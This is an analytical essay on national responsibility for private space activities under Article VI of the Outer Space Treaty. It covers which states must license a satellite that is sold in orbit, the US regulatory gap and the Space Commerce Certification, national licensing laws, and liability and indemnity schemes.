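Cheng also started from jurisdiction, but his exception for a state with a stronger claim works as a tie-break. Stotler notes that Cheng framed the test in terms of "jurisaction", his own word for a state's power to carry out and enforce its law, as distinct from its power to make it. A country can pass laws for its citizens abroad but cannot send police after them without the host country's consent, so Cheng ranks territory above nationality. When a company from one country runs a satellite from another, the country with the control room has the better claim.

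Cheng's tie-break gives the duty to a government that can enforce it, but it also lets a company end its home state's responsibility by moving its control room abroad. Under the jurisdiction test without the tie-break, the home state would remain responsible alongside the host state.

Resolution 68/74, the General Assembly's 2013 advice on national space laws, is closer to this second approach. In the passage that von der Dunk quotes, it recommends that a state take jurisdiction over space activities conducted from its territory, and that it license and supervise what its citizens and companies do elsewhere. If another state is exercising jurisdiction, the home state should "consider forbearing from duplicative requirements". The home state remains responsible even if it waives those requirements.

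Von der Dunk surveyed the laws of 28 states, counting Hong Kong separately from China, to show that governments share his view. Nearly all of those with a general licensing law claimed authority both over activities on their territory and over their nationals abroad, though the details differ. He concludes that the meaning of "national activities" is no longer in doubt.

The survey does not justify that much confidence. Some of the laws deal only with registration and, as Pedrazzi admits, usually reveal little about Article VI. The survey also leaves out most of the treaty's more than one hundred parties. He adds that governments may license widely only as a precaution, in case a broad interpretation prevails, although he thinks their laws still help confirm that interpretation. Even so, the laws are the best evidence available, and neither of the rival tests has comparable support.

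Article VI refers to the "appropriate" state in the singular, which raises the smaller question of whether more than one state can qualify. Von der Dunk reasons that it must be one of the responsible states, and that the others may add their own licensing. Pedrazzi allows for several appropriate states. The difference matters if each government assumes that another is supervising. On the attribution reading, a responsible state will answer for a breach whichever government issued the licence, so it would be wise to check that at least one government is supervising.

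### One satellite, four states

Suppose that a company incorporated in state A runs a communications satellite in low orbit from a control room in state B. The company bought the launch from a rocket company in state C, and A entered the satellite in its register. Five years later, the company sells the satellite, still in orbit, to a company incorporated in state D, which runs it from D. All four states have joined the treaties. The table shows which states must answer for which company under the jurisdiction test, assuming that private acts in space count as the state's own.

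| | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Must authorize and supervise, and is responsible | A and B; C for the launch | D; also A, if registration is a sufficient link |
| Liable as a launching state | C and A | C and A |
| State of registry | A | A |

Before the sale, A and B share responsibility for the satellite's operation because the company is A's national and works in B. Cheng's tie-break would make B solely responsible, whereas a pure nationality test would assign responsibility only to A. A might let B do the detailed inspections, as the 2013 resolution suggests, but A would still be responsible. C has to authorize the launch from its territory, but that gives it no control over how the company runs the satellite afterwards.

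C is clearly a launching state, because the rocket left from its soil. Whether A is one too depends on who "procures" a launch when a company pays for it. If the company's act counts as the state's own, A procured the launch. Pedrazzi describes a similar argument that when a company launches from the high seas, which belong to no country, its home state counts as the state that launches. Someone who rejects attribution could argue that A procured nothing, but A would find this hard to maintain after registering the satellite, since only launching states may do so. Attribution might even make B a launching state because the company works there, although B neither launched nor registered anything.

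### What a sale in orbit changes

D's company now commands the satellite from D's territory, so D must authorize and supervise it. B's responsibility ends when its control room stops sending commands. On Pedrazzi's view, A remains responsible because its register still lists the satellite, even though the owner, the staff and the control room are all in D. A can reduce this problem by withholding permission for the sale until D has agreed to supervise the buyer. The 2013 resolution recommends that supervision continue through a transfer and suggests that national laws may require permission for a transfer.

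Launching-state status does not pass to D, because it depends on a state's part in the launch, which happened five years before D became involved. Buying a satellite does not count as procuring its launch. D cannot become the state of registry either, because it is not a launching state. The rule also prevents a country from escaping liability by letting its company sell a failing satellite to a buyer in a country that could not pay.

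New Skies Satellites, a company in The Hague, took over satellites that were already in orbit. In 2003 the Netherlands told the United Nations that it was not their launching state but accepted responsibility for their operation under Article VI. It is less clear whether the buyer's state is a launching state if the buyer orders a satellite before launch and takes delivery in orbit. The launch then happens on the buyer's behalf, so the buyer's state looks much more like one that procured the launch.

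Under the Liability Convention, if the satellite later falls on a town in a fifth country, A and C owe full compensation, while D, whose company was running it, owes nothing. A therefore needs a separate agreement, preferably made before the sale, in which D promises to reimburse it.

Under the Convention, liability for a collision in orbit depends on fault, which could leave the victim with nobody to claim from. Suppose D's operator carelessly steers a satellite into a foreign one. D is responsible for the operator but is not a launching state. A and C are launching states but were not careless. The victim's best argument against A would be that registration keeps A responsible for whoever flies the satellite, and so for the operator's fault. If that failed, the victim would have to argue that D breached the Outer Space Treaty, for instance the duty to pay due regard to other countries'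 interests. No court or claims commission has decided such a case, so this analysis rests only on the treaties' definitions.

### Flags of convenience

Shipowners have long registered vessels in countries such as Panama and Liberia to pay less in taxes and wages and face lighter regulation, a practice known as sailing under a flag of convenience. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, but this requirement has done little to stop the practice. The space treaties require no such link between a company and the state that licenses it.

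A space company might incorporate in a lenient state to get its licence sooner, with fewer questions about debris or reliability. It might also save money on accidents. Companies owe nothing at the international level for the damage they cause, as von der Dunk explains, so a launching state has a strong incentive to make them reimburse whatever it has to pay. A state that does not require this gives the company free insurance at its taxpayers' expense. The state's regulators may also be unable to judge the company's plans. Von der Dunk questions whether governments in general will keep enough expertise, now that large private operators, particularly in the United States, can hire so many of the best people. A small country with one or two licensing officials would find it even harder to keep that expertise.

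A company that chooses a state for its rules is not always evading supervision. According to von der Dunk, Luxembourg's space resources law is open only to companies under Luxembourg's personal jurisdiction, so a foreign firm must set up a local entity to use it. Luxembourg then has a company to supervise and cannot easily deny that the company's activities are national.

Reincorporating in a lenient state helps a space company less than reflagging helps a shipowner. If the company's engineers stay where they are, the country where they work remains responsible under the jurisdiction test. The launching state has to pay for damage no matter who regulates the operator, so it has reason to check the operator itself before launch. Space also has no equivalent of Panama's open ship register, because only launching states may register a satellite. A lenient state could qualify as a launching state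 by treating its new company's purchase of a launch as its own, but it would then be liable for damage too.

Export controls are a more practical obstacle. The United States restricts the export of launch systems and sensitive equipment with both civilian and military uses, and the European Union has its own common control list. An American company cannot simply take its designs to a country with easier rules, and selling a satellite in orbit to a foreign buyer may also require an export licence.

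Radio rules are a weaker check. Under the rules of the International Telecommunication Union, only a state can obtain frequencies, which it then assigns to a private operator. Von der Dunk notes that this is usually the state with territorial jurisdiction over the operator. Other countries can object if they expect harmful interference, but the procedure does not test whether the satellite is safe or whether the state is a competent supervisor. Small states can also make money from these filings. Tonga, which had no satellites, filed for sixteen orbital positions in the late 1980s, kept a handful, and later leased out some of those.

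The 2013 resolution advises against duplicative requirements, but this gives a strict home state little excuse not to regulate a company operating abroad. The home state's safety review duplicates nothing if the host country has no such review.

The launching state has little financial reason to look for breaches that cause no damage, such as contamination of a scientific site on the Moon. If a company moves both its office and its staff to a lenient state, other governments might not look closely at a mission that risks such a breach.

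## The American dispute over whether every private activity needs a license

Even in the United States, which leads the world in commercial spaceflight, some private missions are not clearly covered by any regulator. Congress has never passed a general law requiring a licence for private activity in space, only separate laws for particular activities. American lawyers disagree about whether companies are free to do whatever those laws leave out, and whether Article VI lets a federal agency stop them.

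### Three licences and the gap between them

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the Department of Transportation, licenses launch and re-entry and includes insurance requirements in its licenses. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses the use of radio frequencies and attaches rules on orbital debris. The Department of Commerce licenses remote sensing, mostly taking pictures of the Earth from orbit.

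No statute clearly puts an agency in charge of the other things a spacecraft might do after launch. The Office of Space Commerce's *Department of Commerce Proposal Responding to Executive Order 14335 Section 5* (2026) lists manufacturing and computing in orbit, satellite servicing, private space stations and work on the Moon as activities outside the existing laws. A servicing craft, for example, docks with another satellite to refuel or repair it. The FAA licenses the rocket and the FCC licenses the radio, but neither has a clear mandate to decide whether to allow the docking.

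The gap is narrower than that list suggests, because nearly every spacecraft needs a radio, which the FCC licenses. Between 2023 and 2024 the FCC updated its rules on close approaches, reliability and debris. According to Mondaq's *The US Office Of Space Commerce Seeks Industry Feedback*, these rules are the most detailed federal guidance for many servicing missions. But the FCC's power comes from communications law, and it is hard to see how that power would extend to a mining machine that disturbs a scientific site on the Moon.

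The FAA also reviews payloads, meaning whatever a rocket carries. If a payload needs no other licence, the agency may prevent a launch that would jeopardize public safety, national security or a foreign policy interest of the United States. This review became the government's main way of applying Article VI to missions that no other agency licensed.

### From the nuclear tug to Moon Express

Letters that Montgomery obtained under the Freedom of Information Act show that the FAA did not use the review consistently (*US Regulators May Not Prevent Private Space Activity*, 2018). In 1999 INTRASPACE wanted to fly a nuclear-powered space tug. An FAA manager wrote in a draft letter to the company that he could find no agency with continuing control over the tug once it was in orbit, and that there would be no launch licence without a favourable review. In 2004 the agency approved a model of an orbiting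 habitat from Bigelow Aerospace without raising this problem. Ten years later Bigelow asked about a habitat on the Moon. The FAA encouraged it to keep investing and said that a licensing framework was under discussion, but did not repeat the firm assurance it had given in 2004.

In April 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy told Congress that existing rules did not provide "clear avenues" for meeting Article VI obligations on new commercial activities. Moon Express, an American company planning to put a small lander on the Moon, needed a decision on its mission before Congress was likely to legislate. The FAA consulted the State Department and announced a favourable review of the mission on 3 August 2016.

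The FAA said that its decision complied with Article VI. Moon Express had described in its application what it would and would not do, and the agency reasoned that it could provide continuing supervision by enforcing those statements. It also warned that this approach might not work for every mission and that it might need more authority from Congress.

The approval solved the company's immediate problem, but supervision would have been limited. Montgomery cites a congressional report from when the FAA gained its power over re-entry, which stressed that the agency was not to exercise authority in orbit. Once the lander was on its way to the Moon, the FAA would have had little leverage if the company broke its promises, beyond withholding approval of its next mission. The lander never flew, so nobody found out whether the promises were enforceable.

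### Whether Article VI binds companies without an act of Congress

Montgomery, a space lawyer who taught at the Catholic University of America, argues, mainly on constitutional grounds, that the FAA cannot lawfully block a mission merely because no agency supervises it. The Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, but courts enforce a treaty as domestic law only if it is "self-executing", meaning it takes effect without further legislation. Other treaties are promises to foreign governments that Congress has to turn into law before courts can enforce them.

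The distinction goes back to *Foster v. Neilson* (1829), a Supreme Court case about a treaty with Spain. In the English text, Spanish land grants "shall be ratified and confirmed", and the Court held that Congress had to ratify them. Four years later the Court considered the Spanish text, under which title "shall remain" with the landowners, and decided that the treaty was self-executing after all.

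The leading modern case is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). The International Court of Justice had ruled against the United States, and President George W. Bush directed state courts to give effect to the ruling. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with such decisions. The Supreme Court treated this as a commitment to future action, which Congress had not taken and the president could not take alone.

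Montgomery interprets "shall require authorization and continuing supervision" in the same way. Someone in government has to impose the requirement, and must first decide what counts as authorization, how often inspections must happen to count as continuing supervision, and which activities to cover. The Constitution leaves those policy choices to Congress. She also cites the 1967 Senate testimony of Arthur Goldberg, the chief American negotiator. He said that only the provisions he had identified were self-executing, and Article VI was not among them.

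She is probably right. A judge would find it hard to hold a company to a treaty provision that names no regulator, procedure or penalty. Dembling's view that unregulated private activity would be unlawful does not contradict her, because he called the ban a matter of "treaty obligation". A country owes that obligation to other countries, and he did not discuss whether it also bound companies under domestic law.

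The FAA may still have had the power to act. Unlike President Bush in *Medellín*, it has a statute to rely on, the payload law, and it could reasonably argue that a launch that put the United States in breach of a treaty would jeopardize a foreign policy interest. Montgomery answers that if the president's own foreign policy powers do not let him enforce such a treaty, an agency's cannot either. She adds that Congress withheld authority over activities in orbit from the FAA, and that an agency that refuses a mission because no regulator oversees it is deciding for Congress what needs regulating.

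The comparison with the president is weak because the FAA would be acting under a law that Congress passed. A stronger objection is that the FAA's power covers only payloads that need no other license, and most need one from the FCC. The FAA also could not rely much on its own reading of the statute, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that courts should no longer defer to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous laws.

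### Whether the duty covers every activity

Montgomery also argues that the treaty leaves each country to decide which private activities need authorization. She points out that Article VI does not contain the word "all". If it covered every activity, she writes, people would need federal permission to brush their teeth or play an instrument in orbit. In her view, Congress could reasonably leave asteroid mining unregulated because it will happen too far away to endanger anyone, and it might leave the hazards of satellite servicing to contracts between companies. Drawing on James Dunstan, another American space lawyer, she adds that the treaty already provides a remedy if a state chooses not to regulate, because the state will be responsible for any damage.

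This part of Montgomery's case is much less persuasive. Article VI refers to "the activities of non-governmental entities" without exception, and a licence for a space station can cover everything its crew does aboard, including brushing their teeth. Dunstan treats responsibility as if it were liability, but a mission can breach the treaty without causing damage that must be paid for. Montgomery says at the outset that she is not analysing US international obligations. Yet she later suggests that Congress may already have done all that Article VI requires, which is a claim about those obligations.

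Michael Listner, an attorney who advises on space policy, rejects this argument in an essay for SpaceNews. He argues that private space activity is not a right and compares it to driving, which a state allows on conditions and can forbid to people who break them. He reads the word "shall" in Article VI as creating a duty to authorize and supervise, and says a government may refuse permission altogether. He adds that the United States has licensed private missions on this understanding for more than thirty years, and that other countries have adopted similar laws.

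Listner makes the stronger argument about what the United States owes other countries, but he does not show that an American agency can act without a statute. He writes that a ratified treaty has the same effect as an act of Congress, but does not address the question the Supreme Court decided in *Medellín*. His comparison with driving also supports Montgomery's position, since a state can take away a driver's license only because its legislature passed a law about driving. Even if private spaceflight is a privilege, an official still needs legal authority to refuse it.

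The executive branch has taken a view close to Listner's on the international duty. Both the White House report of April 2016 and Egan's speech that year as the State Department's legal adviser raised the duty in connection with new private missions. The speech gave no agency new powers. It matters more abroad, because the legal adviser speaks for his government on treaties and other countries can quote his words back to it.

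In a 2015 law, Congress told the president to promote Americans' right to explore for and recover space resources, subject to federal authorization and continuing supervision. Montgomery is correct that these words do not themselves create a licence, but they are hard to reconcile with her suggestion that Congress may have considered mining and decided that it needed no oversight.

The Secure World Foundation (2017), which works on the sustainable use of space, also made a commercial argument for rules in a statement for a congressional hearing in March 2017. It warned that unfettered access could harm American companies themselves. As more countries acquired private operators, American companies would need a predictable legal framework to protect their investments from foreign competitors.

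Separating the international question from the domestic one resolves much of the disagreement. The United States can owe other countries a duty to supervise every private mission even if no American official has the power to carry it out. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, a government cannot excuse a breach by pointing to its own law. If Montgomery's argument won in an American court, the company would be free to fly, but other governments could still complain that nobody was supervising it.

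### Congress fails to choose a regulator

Few people in Washington defended the gap itself. In testimony for the Senate Commerce Committee's 2017 hearing *Reopening the American Frontier*, Dunstan and his colleague Berin Szóka, who both favour light regulation, called the "regulatory gap" the next challenge for Congress. The harder questions were which department should fill it and how strictly that department should regulate.

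According to SpacePolicyOnline's *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026), the Commerce and Transportation departments were rivals over mission authorization for years. The Obama administration chose Transportation in the plan that Congress had requested in 2015, but congressional Republicans preferred Commerce. In 2017 the House Science Committee put forward the American Space Commerce Free Enterprise Act, which Montgomery describes as covering more activities than existing law but fewer than the White House had proposed. Legislation to give Commerce the job almost passed in 2018 but failed at the last minute for unrelated reasons.

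The next serious attempt came in 2023 with a House bill, H.R. 6131. The Alliance for Space Development's *ASD Primary Objectives* explains that the bill was meant to clarify what compliance with the space treaties required and which agencies were responsible for it. Just before the committee was due to consider the bill, the Biden administration sent Congress its own, very different proposal. SpacePolicyOnline reports that the effort then stalled again.

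### The Space Commerce Certification

President Trump signed Executive Order 14335 on 13 August 2025. Section 5 required the Department of Commerce to propose a way of authorizing individual missions "covered by Article VI" but "not clearly or straightforwardly governed by existing regulatory frameworks". Although the order was meant to cut regulation, it was written on the assumption that Article VI applies to these missions. On that point the Trump administration agreed with the Obama White House rather than Montgomery.

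The Office of Space Commerce, a small office within the department, presented a draft concept in December 2025 and published a fuller proposal on 24 March 2026. Under the proposal, American companies could choose to apply to the office for a free Space Commerce Certification for each mission. Ordinary communications and imaging satellites would not be eligible, because existing laws cover them.

An applicant would name the Americans responsible for the mission, describe the spacecraft and what it is made of, and give the launch arrangements. It would also state where and when the operations would take place and when they would end, and agree to report any material change. The office would do its own basic checks while other agencies looked for problems with national security, foreign policy, international obligations and safe operation. The office would have to consult the Departments of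 State and War, NASA, the FAA and the FCC before issuing a certificate.

Other agencies would have 30 days to object, and the office would treat silence as approval, according to Payload's *Commerce Unveils One-Stop Licensing Proposal for Novel Space Missions* (2026). The office would aim to decide within 120 days of receiving a complete application. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that agencies could ask for more than 30 days and that the office could extend the review to 180. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has promised a "presumption of approval". The grounds for refusal include harm to national security and the risk of breaching the United States' international obligations, so Article VI would at least come up in the review.

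The Office of Space Commerce opened a pilot phase on 20 August 2026. Its *Call For Interest* (2026) states that a certificate issued during the pilot would "have no direct legal effect". Participants still need their FAA and FCC licences, and those agencies may decide whether to consider the certificate. On 12 November, the office chose four companies from nearly 40 applicants, according to The Vanguard USA's *Space Commerce Office Picks 4 Firms for Certification Pilot* (2026): Cowboy Space Corporation, Portal Space Systems, Starcloud and SpaceMD, a subsidiary of the space manufacturer Redwire. Later that month it published a draft application form for public comment. According to the office's *Space Commerce Certification* page, it was then still evaluating the four companies' mission concepts and had not announced a certificate.

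### The legal basis for a voluntary scheme

The office bases its authority on a statute that directs it to foster the growth of the American space industry and seek the removal of obstacles to space commerce. It considers this authority sufficient because applying would be voluntary.

Dunstan (2026) disagrees in *Comments of TechFreedom*, a submission from the technology policy think tank where he works. He likes the design and has long called for something similar. But Congress has given Commerce authority over remote sensing and a general task of promoting the industry, and he does not think either lets the department regulate everything else. An executive order cannot grant that authority, and this one only asked the department to "propose" a process. He thinks testing the scheme before legislating is backwards. He also wants companies to be able to appeal refusals, and fears a secretive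 review in which officials favor some companies over others.

Mondaq's *Cleared For Launch* (2026) objects to the scheme on procedural grounds. American agencies normally have to publish draft rules and invite comments before adopting them, and the office appears to avoid this by calling the scheme voluntary. Yet launching a rocket is also voluntary, and the FAA still has to make rules for it. The office answers that companies can use the existing licensing processes instead, but the reason for the scheme is that those processes do not properly cover novel missions.

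The industry has mostly welcomed the plan, to judge from Breaking Defense's *Industry bullish on DOC draft license process for novel space activities* (2026). But Swope (2026) warns in *Does the Space Commerce Certification Create or Reduce Red Tape?* that it may add to the uncertainty it is supposed to reduce. Whether he is right depends largely on the FAA and the FCC. Companies will save time if the two agencies accept the certificate in place of parts of their own reviews, but will otherwise have a fourth application to file.

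### Meeting a treaty duty without a statute

The voluntary design also causes a difficulty under Article VI, which provides that private activities "shall require" authorization. A company could skip the certificate, obtain its launch and radio licences, and start work on the Moon without breaking American law. For such missions, the proposal mentions only that Commerce may work with other agencies to "maintain insight" into what the company is doing. The office cannot easily go further, because compelling companies is the step that would most clearly need a statute.

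The American position has a reasonable defence. The treaty prescribes no form of authorization, and a payload review, a launch licence and a radio licence give the government several chances to stop a mission it objects to. For most missions, those checks probably count as authorization.

The proposal's approach to supervision is harder to defend. The FCC would waive its debris rules for certified missions and make compliance with the certificate a condition of the radio licence. It could then punish a company for breaking a commitment, but only if that commitment concerned the FCC's own statutory interests. This would probably cover a promise to dispose of a satellite safely, but it might not cover a promise to keep microbes away from lunar ice, even though that promise is closer to what the treaty is about.

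Even without a statute, the duty has influenced officials and companies. It made FAA staff reluctant to approve the nuclear tug, and Moon Express sought the government's approval before it had a launch licence to apply for. But officials had to improvise, and a company's prospects depended on when it asked and how cautious the agency was that year. The lack of a law gave companies less freedom than Montgomery's argument suggests, since some told her that their investors believed Article VI required authorization.

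Part of the trouble is that Congress writes space laws for one activity at a time, so each new kind of mission falls outside the licensing system until Congress agrees on a regulator. Montgomery notes that British and French statutes require regulation of all space activities. A British company with a new idea may wait a long time for its licence, but it knows that it needs one and which law it has to satisfy.

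## How licensing laws carry out the duty

Article VI left each country to design its own system, and most took decades to begin. The British and French parliaments chose to write general space statutes, which companies in those countries can consult.

### From the treaty to national laws

Norway passed the first licensing law on 13 June 1969, just before it ratified the treaty. The law requires a ministry's permission for any launch into space from Norwegian territory, ships or aircraft, and for launches by Norwegians from places that belong to no state, such as the high seas. Sweden followed in 1982 with a law that covered operating satellites as well as launching them. The United States passed its Commercial Space Launch Act in 1984, and the United Kingdom passed its Outer Space Act in 1986, which took effect in 1989.

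A few more countries passed space laws in the 1990s, including Russia, South Africa, Ukraine and Australia. A larger group followed after 2000: Belgium in 2005, the Netherlands in 2007, France in 2008, Austria in 2011, Japan in 2016, New Zealand in 2017, Luxembourg in 2020 and Italy in 2025. In 2017, fifty years after the treaty was signed, Germany still had only a law on satellite data, despite its large satellite industry.

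Nearly 60 countries had some kind of space regulations by 2025, according to the OECD's *Strategic capabilities and competitiveness in the space economy* (2026), a chapter in its survey of the space industry. The survey's press release, *Governments remain central to fostering competitiveness and innovation in the space economy* (2026), reports a 50 percent increase over the past decade, which implies that about 40 countries had them in the mid-2010s.

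The count of 60 may include states with no licensing law, because it starts in 1958, nine years before the treaty, and covers any "regulatory instrument". Even so, it is only about half the number of states that have joined the treaty. Many of the rest have no private space companies and may see little reason to legislate. But without a law, a government may have no power to stop the first such company that starts operating there.

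### Whether the treaty or the market drove the laws

The timing of these laws fits commercial demand much better than the treaty alone, which would have led to most of them around 1970. In September 1982 the Texan company Space Services launched a privately funded rocket, the Conestoga, on a short test flight over the Gulf of Mexico. No agency was in charge of private launches, so the company had to collect approvals from several, including an export licence from the State Department. Congress passed the launch act two years later.

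New Zealand wrote its law because of one company, Rocket Lab, which had chosen to launch from the Māhia Peninsula. The OECD chapter explains that law and the British Space Industry Act of 2018 as efforts to regulate emerging commercial activity at home. Luxembourg passed a general space law in 2020. The satellite operator SES had been based there since 1985, and the government had supervised it under a broadcasting concession.

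France is harder to fit into this account because Arianespace, founded in 1980, sold launches from French Guiana for almost three decades before France had a general space statute. The state could manage without one because its space agency, CNES, was a major shareholder in Arianespace and ran the launch base, which gave the government considerable control over its main operator.

Norway is the best evidence for the treaty's influence, since it legislated in 1969, when it had no commercial launch industry. Commercial demand mostly determined when countries legislated, but the treaty shaped much of what the later laws contained. The British act of 1986, for example, opens by stating its purpose as "to secure compliance with the international obligations of the United Kingdom".

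Countries without a statute were not necessarily in breach of Article VI. Rocket Lab first flew in May 2017, seven months before the New Zealand act took effect, under a contract in which the company accepted the government's conditions. That contract was authorization in any ordinary sense. Rocket Lab had a reason to sign because it wanted the government's backing, but a contract would not work with a company that refused.

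### The common checklist

By 2013, enough countries had passed space laws that the UN General Assembly could compile their practice in resolution 68/74, *Recommendations on national legislation relevant to the peaceful exploration* (2013). Its eight points cover the scope of a law, the people it applies to, the authority that grants permission, the conditions for permission, supervision, a national register, recovery of money from operators, and transfers of satellites in orbit.

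Governments agreed that the resolution was neither an authoritative interpretation of the space treaties nor a proposal to amend them. Its wording is firmest on permission and supervision, where states "should" require permission and ensure supervision. It is much weaker on recovering what states pay out for a company's accident, where they "could consider" ways to do so. The resolution is not binding, but its points correspond closely to the stages of a licence.

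### Taking a licence apart

The British act of 1986 requires a licence to launch a space object, procure its launch, operate it, or carry on "any activity in outer space", so it can cover kinds of business that nobody had foreseen. It originally applied to British nationals and companies wherever they worked. Since 2021, the 2018 act has covered activities carried out from the United Kingdom, whoever performs them, while the 1986 act still covers what British companies do abroad. The 1986 act also lets ministers exempt an activity if a licence is not necessary to meet the country's international obligations, or if an arrangement with another country already ensures they are met.

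New Zealand licenses launches and payloads separately. A launch company can get a licence that lasts up to five years and covers a series of flights, but every satellite aboard needs a payload permit, including foreign-owned ones. This suits a company that flies the same rocket many times for different customers.

Licensing laws also require checks on the applicant. Under the French act of 2008, the authorities examine a company's moral, financial and professional guarantees, and CNES engineers check its systems against published technical rules. The rules issued in 2011 limited the risk of killing or injuring anyone on the ground during a launch to 2 in 100,000. Luxembourg's 2020 law requires managers to have a good reputation and relevant experience, and its 2017 law on space resources requires applicants to disclose any shareholder who holds 10 percent or more. The resolution treats an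 applicant's expertise as an optional condition, although it is hard to see how a regulator could judge a mission safe without considering it.

British launch companies must also submit a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that they have reduced the risks as far as is reasonably practicable. They must put named people in charge of safety and security so the regulator knows whom to contact.

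Some licence conditions are technical, such as limits on debris, while others protect the licensing country's foreign policy. In 2019, for example, New Zealand announced that it would not permit payloads that contribute to nuclear weapons programmes or that could interfere with or destroy other countries' spacecraft. Its minister can also refuse a launch licence on grounds of national interest, which gives the government considerable discretion and makes decisions harder for applicants to predict.

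Several countries require new authorization when a satellite is sold in orbit. Under the French act, an operator must obtain authorization before transferring control of a satellite, and a French company must obtain it before taking over a satellite that France has not previously authorized. Belgium's 2005 law lets the minister refuse a transfer to a foreign buyer unless the buyer's government has agreed to cover Belgium against claims, which is the agreement a launching state needs before such a sale.

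Regulators can suspend or revoke a licence, but this threat is weaker once a satellite is in orbit, because someone still has to steer it. Powers to give orders are therefore more useful. French officials can at any time instruct an operator to take safety measures. Under the UK's Outer Space Act 1986, a minister can direct a company to stop an activity or dispose of an object, and can ask a court to enforce the order.

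At the end of a mission, a satellite in low orbit should come down and one in a high orbit should move out of the way. A British licence can include conditions on disposal. The French rules of 2011 gave most satellites in low orbit 25 years to re-enter the atmosphere. The French state takes over an operator's liability for later damage once the operator has met the last of its obligations, or at the latest one year after those obligations fell due. The operator remains liable for damage it caused deliberately. The resolution has no separate point on the end of a mission and mentions dead satellites only in connection with debris guidelines and updates to the register.

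### Continuing supervision in practice

Regulators supervise a launch closely because it is short and they can watch it on site. American licence holders must allow a government observer at the launch site, and the FAA sends safety inspectors. In French Guiana, CNES safety officers track the rocket as it climbs and can order it destroyed if it leaves its planned corridor.

After launch, nobody can visit the spacecraft, so regulators supervise mostly by reading what the operator sends. A British licence can require the company to report the date and place of launch and the basic measurements of the orbit, get approval before departing from that orbit, and allow inspection of its premises, equipment and documents on the ground. British operators typically also report on the condition of their satellites once a year.

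The FCC demands more from SpaceX, which must report twice a year on its Starlink satellites, including their failures and the manoeuvres they make to avoid collisions. SpaceX reported about 25,000 such manoeuvres for the six months to May 2023 and about 144,000 for the six months to May 2025. Part of the increase came from a more cautious threshold for moving a satellite. A regulator can use numbers like these to follow trends and question them, but not to review individual decisions, most of which the satellites' software makes automatically.

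Ground-based radar and telescopes provide an independent check on some of this, since they can show that a satellite has changed orbit, broken up or failed to come down on time. They are much less useful for checking promises about what a machine does on the Moon or how well an operator protects its control system from hackers. For those, a regulator has to inspect the company before launch or rely on its word afterwards.

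Staffing varies widely. In 2024 the FAA's space office had roughly 150 people to oversee about as many launches and re-entries and to process new applications. CNES employs some 2,400 people, and although only a small part of them work on licensing, the licensing team can ask the rest for advice. New Zealand's space agency began in 2016 with a handful of officials. It could rely partly on American regulators, because Rocket Lab is an American company that also needs FAA licences, and the 2017 act lets the minister take foreign authorizations into account.

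Resolution 68/74 gives on-site inspections "or a more general reporting requirement" as examples of supervision, so a country could follow it by collecting reports and never checking them. It is doubtful that this would satisfy Article VI, because the regulator would learn of a problem only when the company chose to mention it.

### Passing the cost back to the company

The Liability Convention makes the launching state pay rather than the company, so governments use domestic law to recover the money. Under Sweden's 1982 act, if the state has to pay under an international agreement, whoever carried out the space activity must reimburse it, unless there are special reasons to the contrary.

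The British act of 1986 went further and required companies to indemnify the government against all claims, without limit. Operators complained that no insurer would cover an unlimited indemnity and that investors disliked it. Parliament amended the act in 2015 so that each licence limits the indemnity, and the government set the limit at €60 million for ordinary satellite missions. As passed in 2018, the newer act allowed but did not require the regulator to set a limit, and the government's policy has been to include one in every licence. The regulator works out the amount of insurance separately for each British launch.

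France set a similar figure. The operator is liable to victims, but its authorization sets a ceiling, which by law must be between €50 million and €70 million, and the state guarantees compensation above that amount. Companies that operate without authorization do not get the guarantee, so a French company has a financial reason to want the licence beyond avoiding the penalty for operating without one.

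A government can recover money in these ways, but it cannot pass on its responsibility for a breach that causes no damage, such as contamination of a site on the Moon.

### A large claim under the American and British schemes

The American scheme for launches and re-entries has three layers. In the first, the company must buy insurance that covers both itself and the government against claims from third parties. The FAA sets the amount by estimating the "maximum probable loss", which losses to the public from a launch have less than about a one in ten million chance of exceeding. The law caps the requirement at $500 million.

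In the second layer, the government pays claims above the insured amount, up to a further $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, or roughly $4 billion today. Congress must first appropriate the money, and the government does not cover claims that result from a company's own wilful misconduct. This layer has always been temporary. The extension passed in 2015 covered licence applications completed by 30 September 2025, so later applicants depend on a further extension. In the third layer, the company is again responsible for any claims above the government's limit.

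Suppose an American rocket breaks up and a large piece hits a refinery abroad, causing $5 billion of damage. The FAA had required the full $500 million of insurance, and the second layer applies. Under the Liability Convention, the United States owes the victim's government the whole $5 billion, whatever the company can afford. The insurer pays the first $500 million and the Treasury pays about $4 billion. The law does not shield the company from the remaining $500 million or so, and victims could sue it. But the American statute, unlike the Swedish one, has no general clause requiring the company to repay what the government pays under the Convention.

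Suppose a British company's satellite falls out of control and does the same damage. The United Kingdom procured the launch and is absolutely liable. It can recover €60 million (about $70 million) from the company, and British taxpayers pay the other $4.93 billion. The table also includes a smaller claim of $300 million.

| Total claim | American launch with $500 million of insurance | British satellite with a €60 million limit |
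|---|---|---|
| $300 million | Insurer pays all of it | Company or its insurer, about $70 million; government, about $230 million |
| $5 billion | Insurer, $500 million; government, about $4 billion; about $500 million above both layers | Company or its insurer, about $70 million; government, about $4.93 billion |

The comparison is imperfect because a launch endangers people on the ground more than a typical satellite does, and the American layers do not cover satellites in orbit. The FCC proposed in 2020 that satellite operators indemnify the government, but postponed the decision after companies objected.

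Both schemes limit what companies can lose in the worst accidents, which weakens their incentive to prevent them. A British operator deciding whether to pay for a more reliable disposal system has to consider a loss of at most €60 million, even if the damage could be many times greater. The usual defence of these limits is that a small company could never pay billions and would go bankrupt, so compulsory insurance makes more money available than unlimited liability would. That is convincing for start-ups but less so for the largest operators. Either way, a government that caps a company's losses has to rely more on technical conditions and inspections to keep it careful.

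### The EU Space Act

European companies face different rules in each country, and some EU members still have no space law. In June 2025 the European Commission proposed a regulation that would apply directly in all 27 member states. According to the International Bar Association's *EU Space Act*, it would harmonize requirements on safety, cybersecurity, resilience and the long-term sustainability of space operations. The Commission sent the proposal on 26 June, according to *Regulation on the safety, resilience and sustainability of space activities* (2026), a progress report from the Council of the EU, where member governments negotiate.

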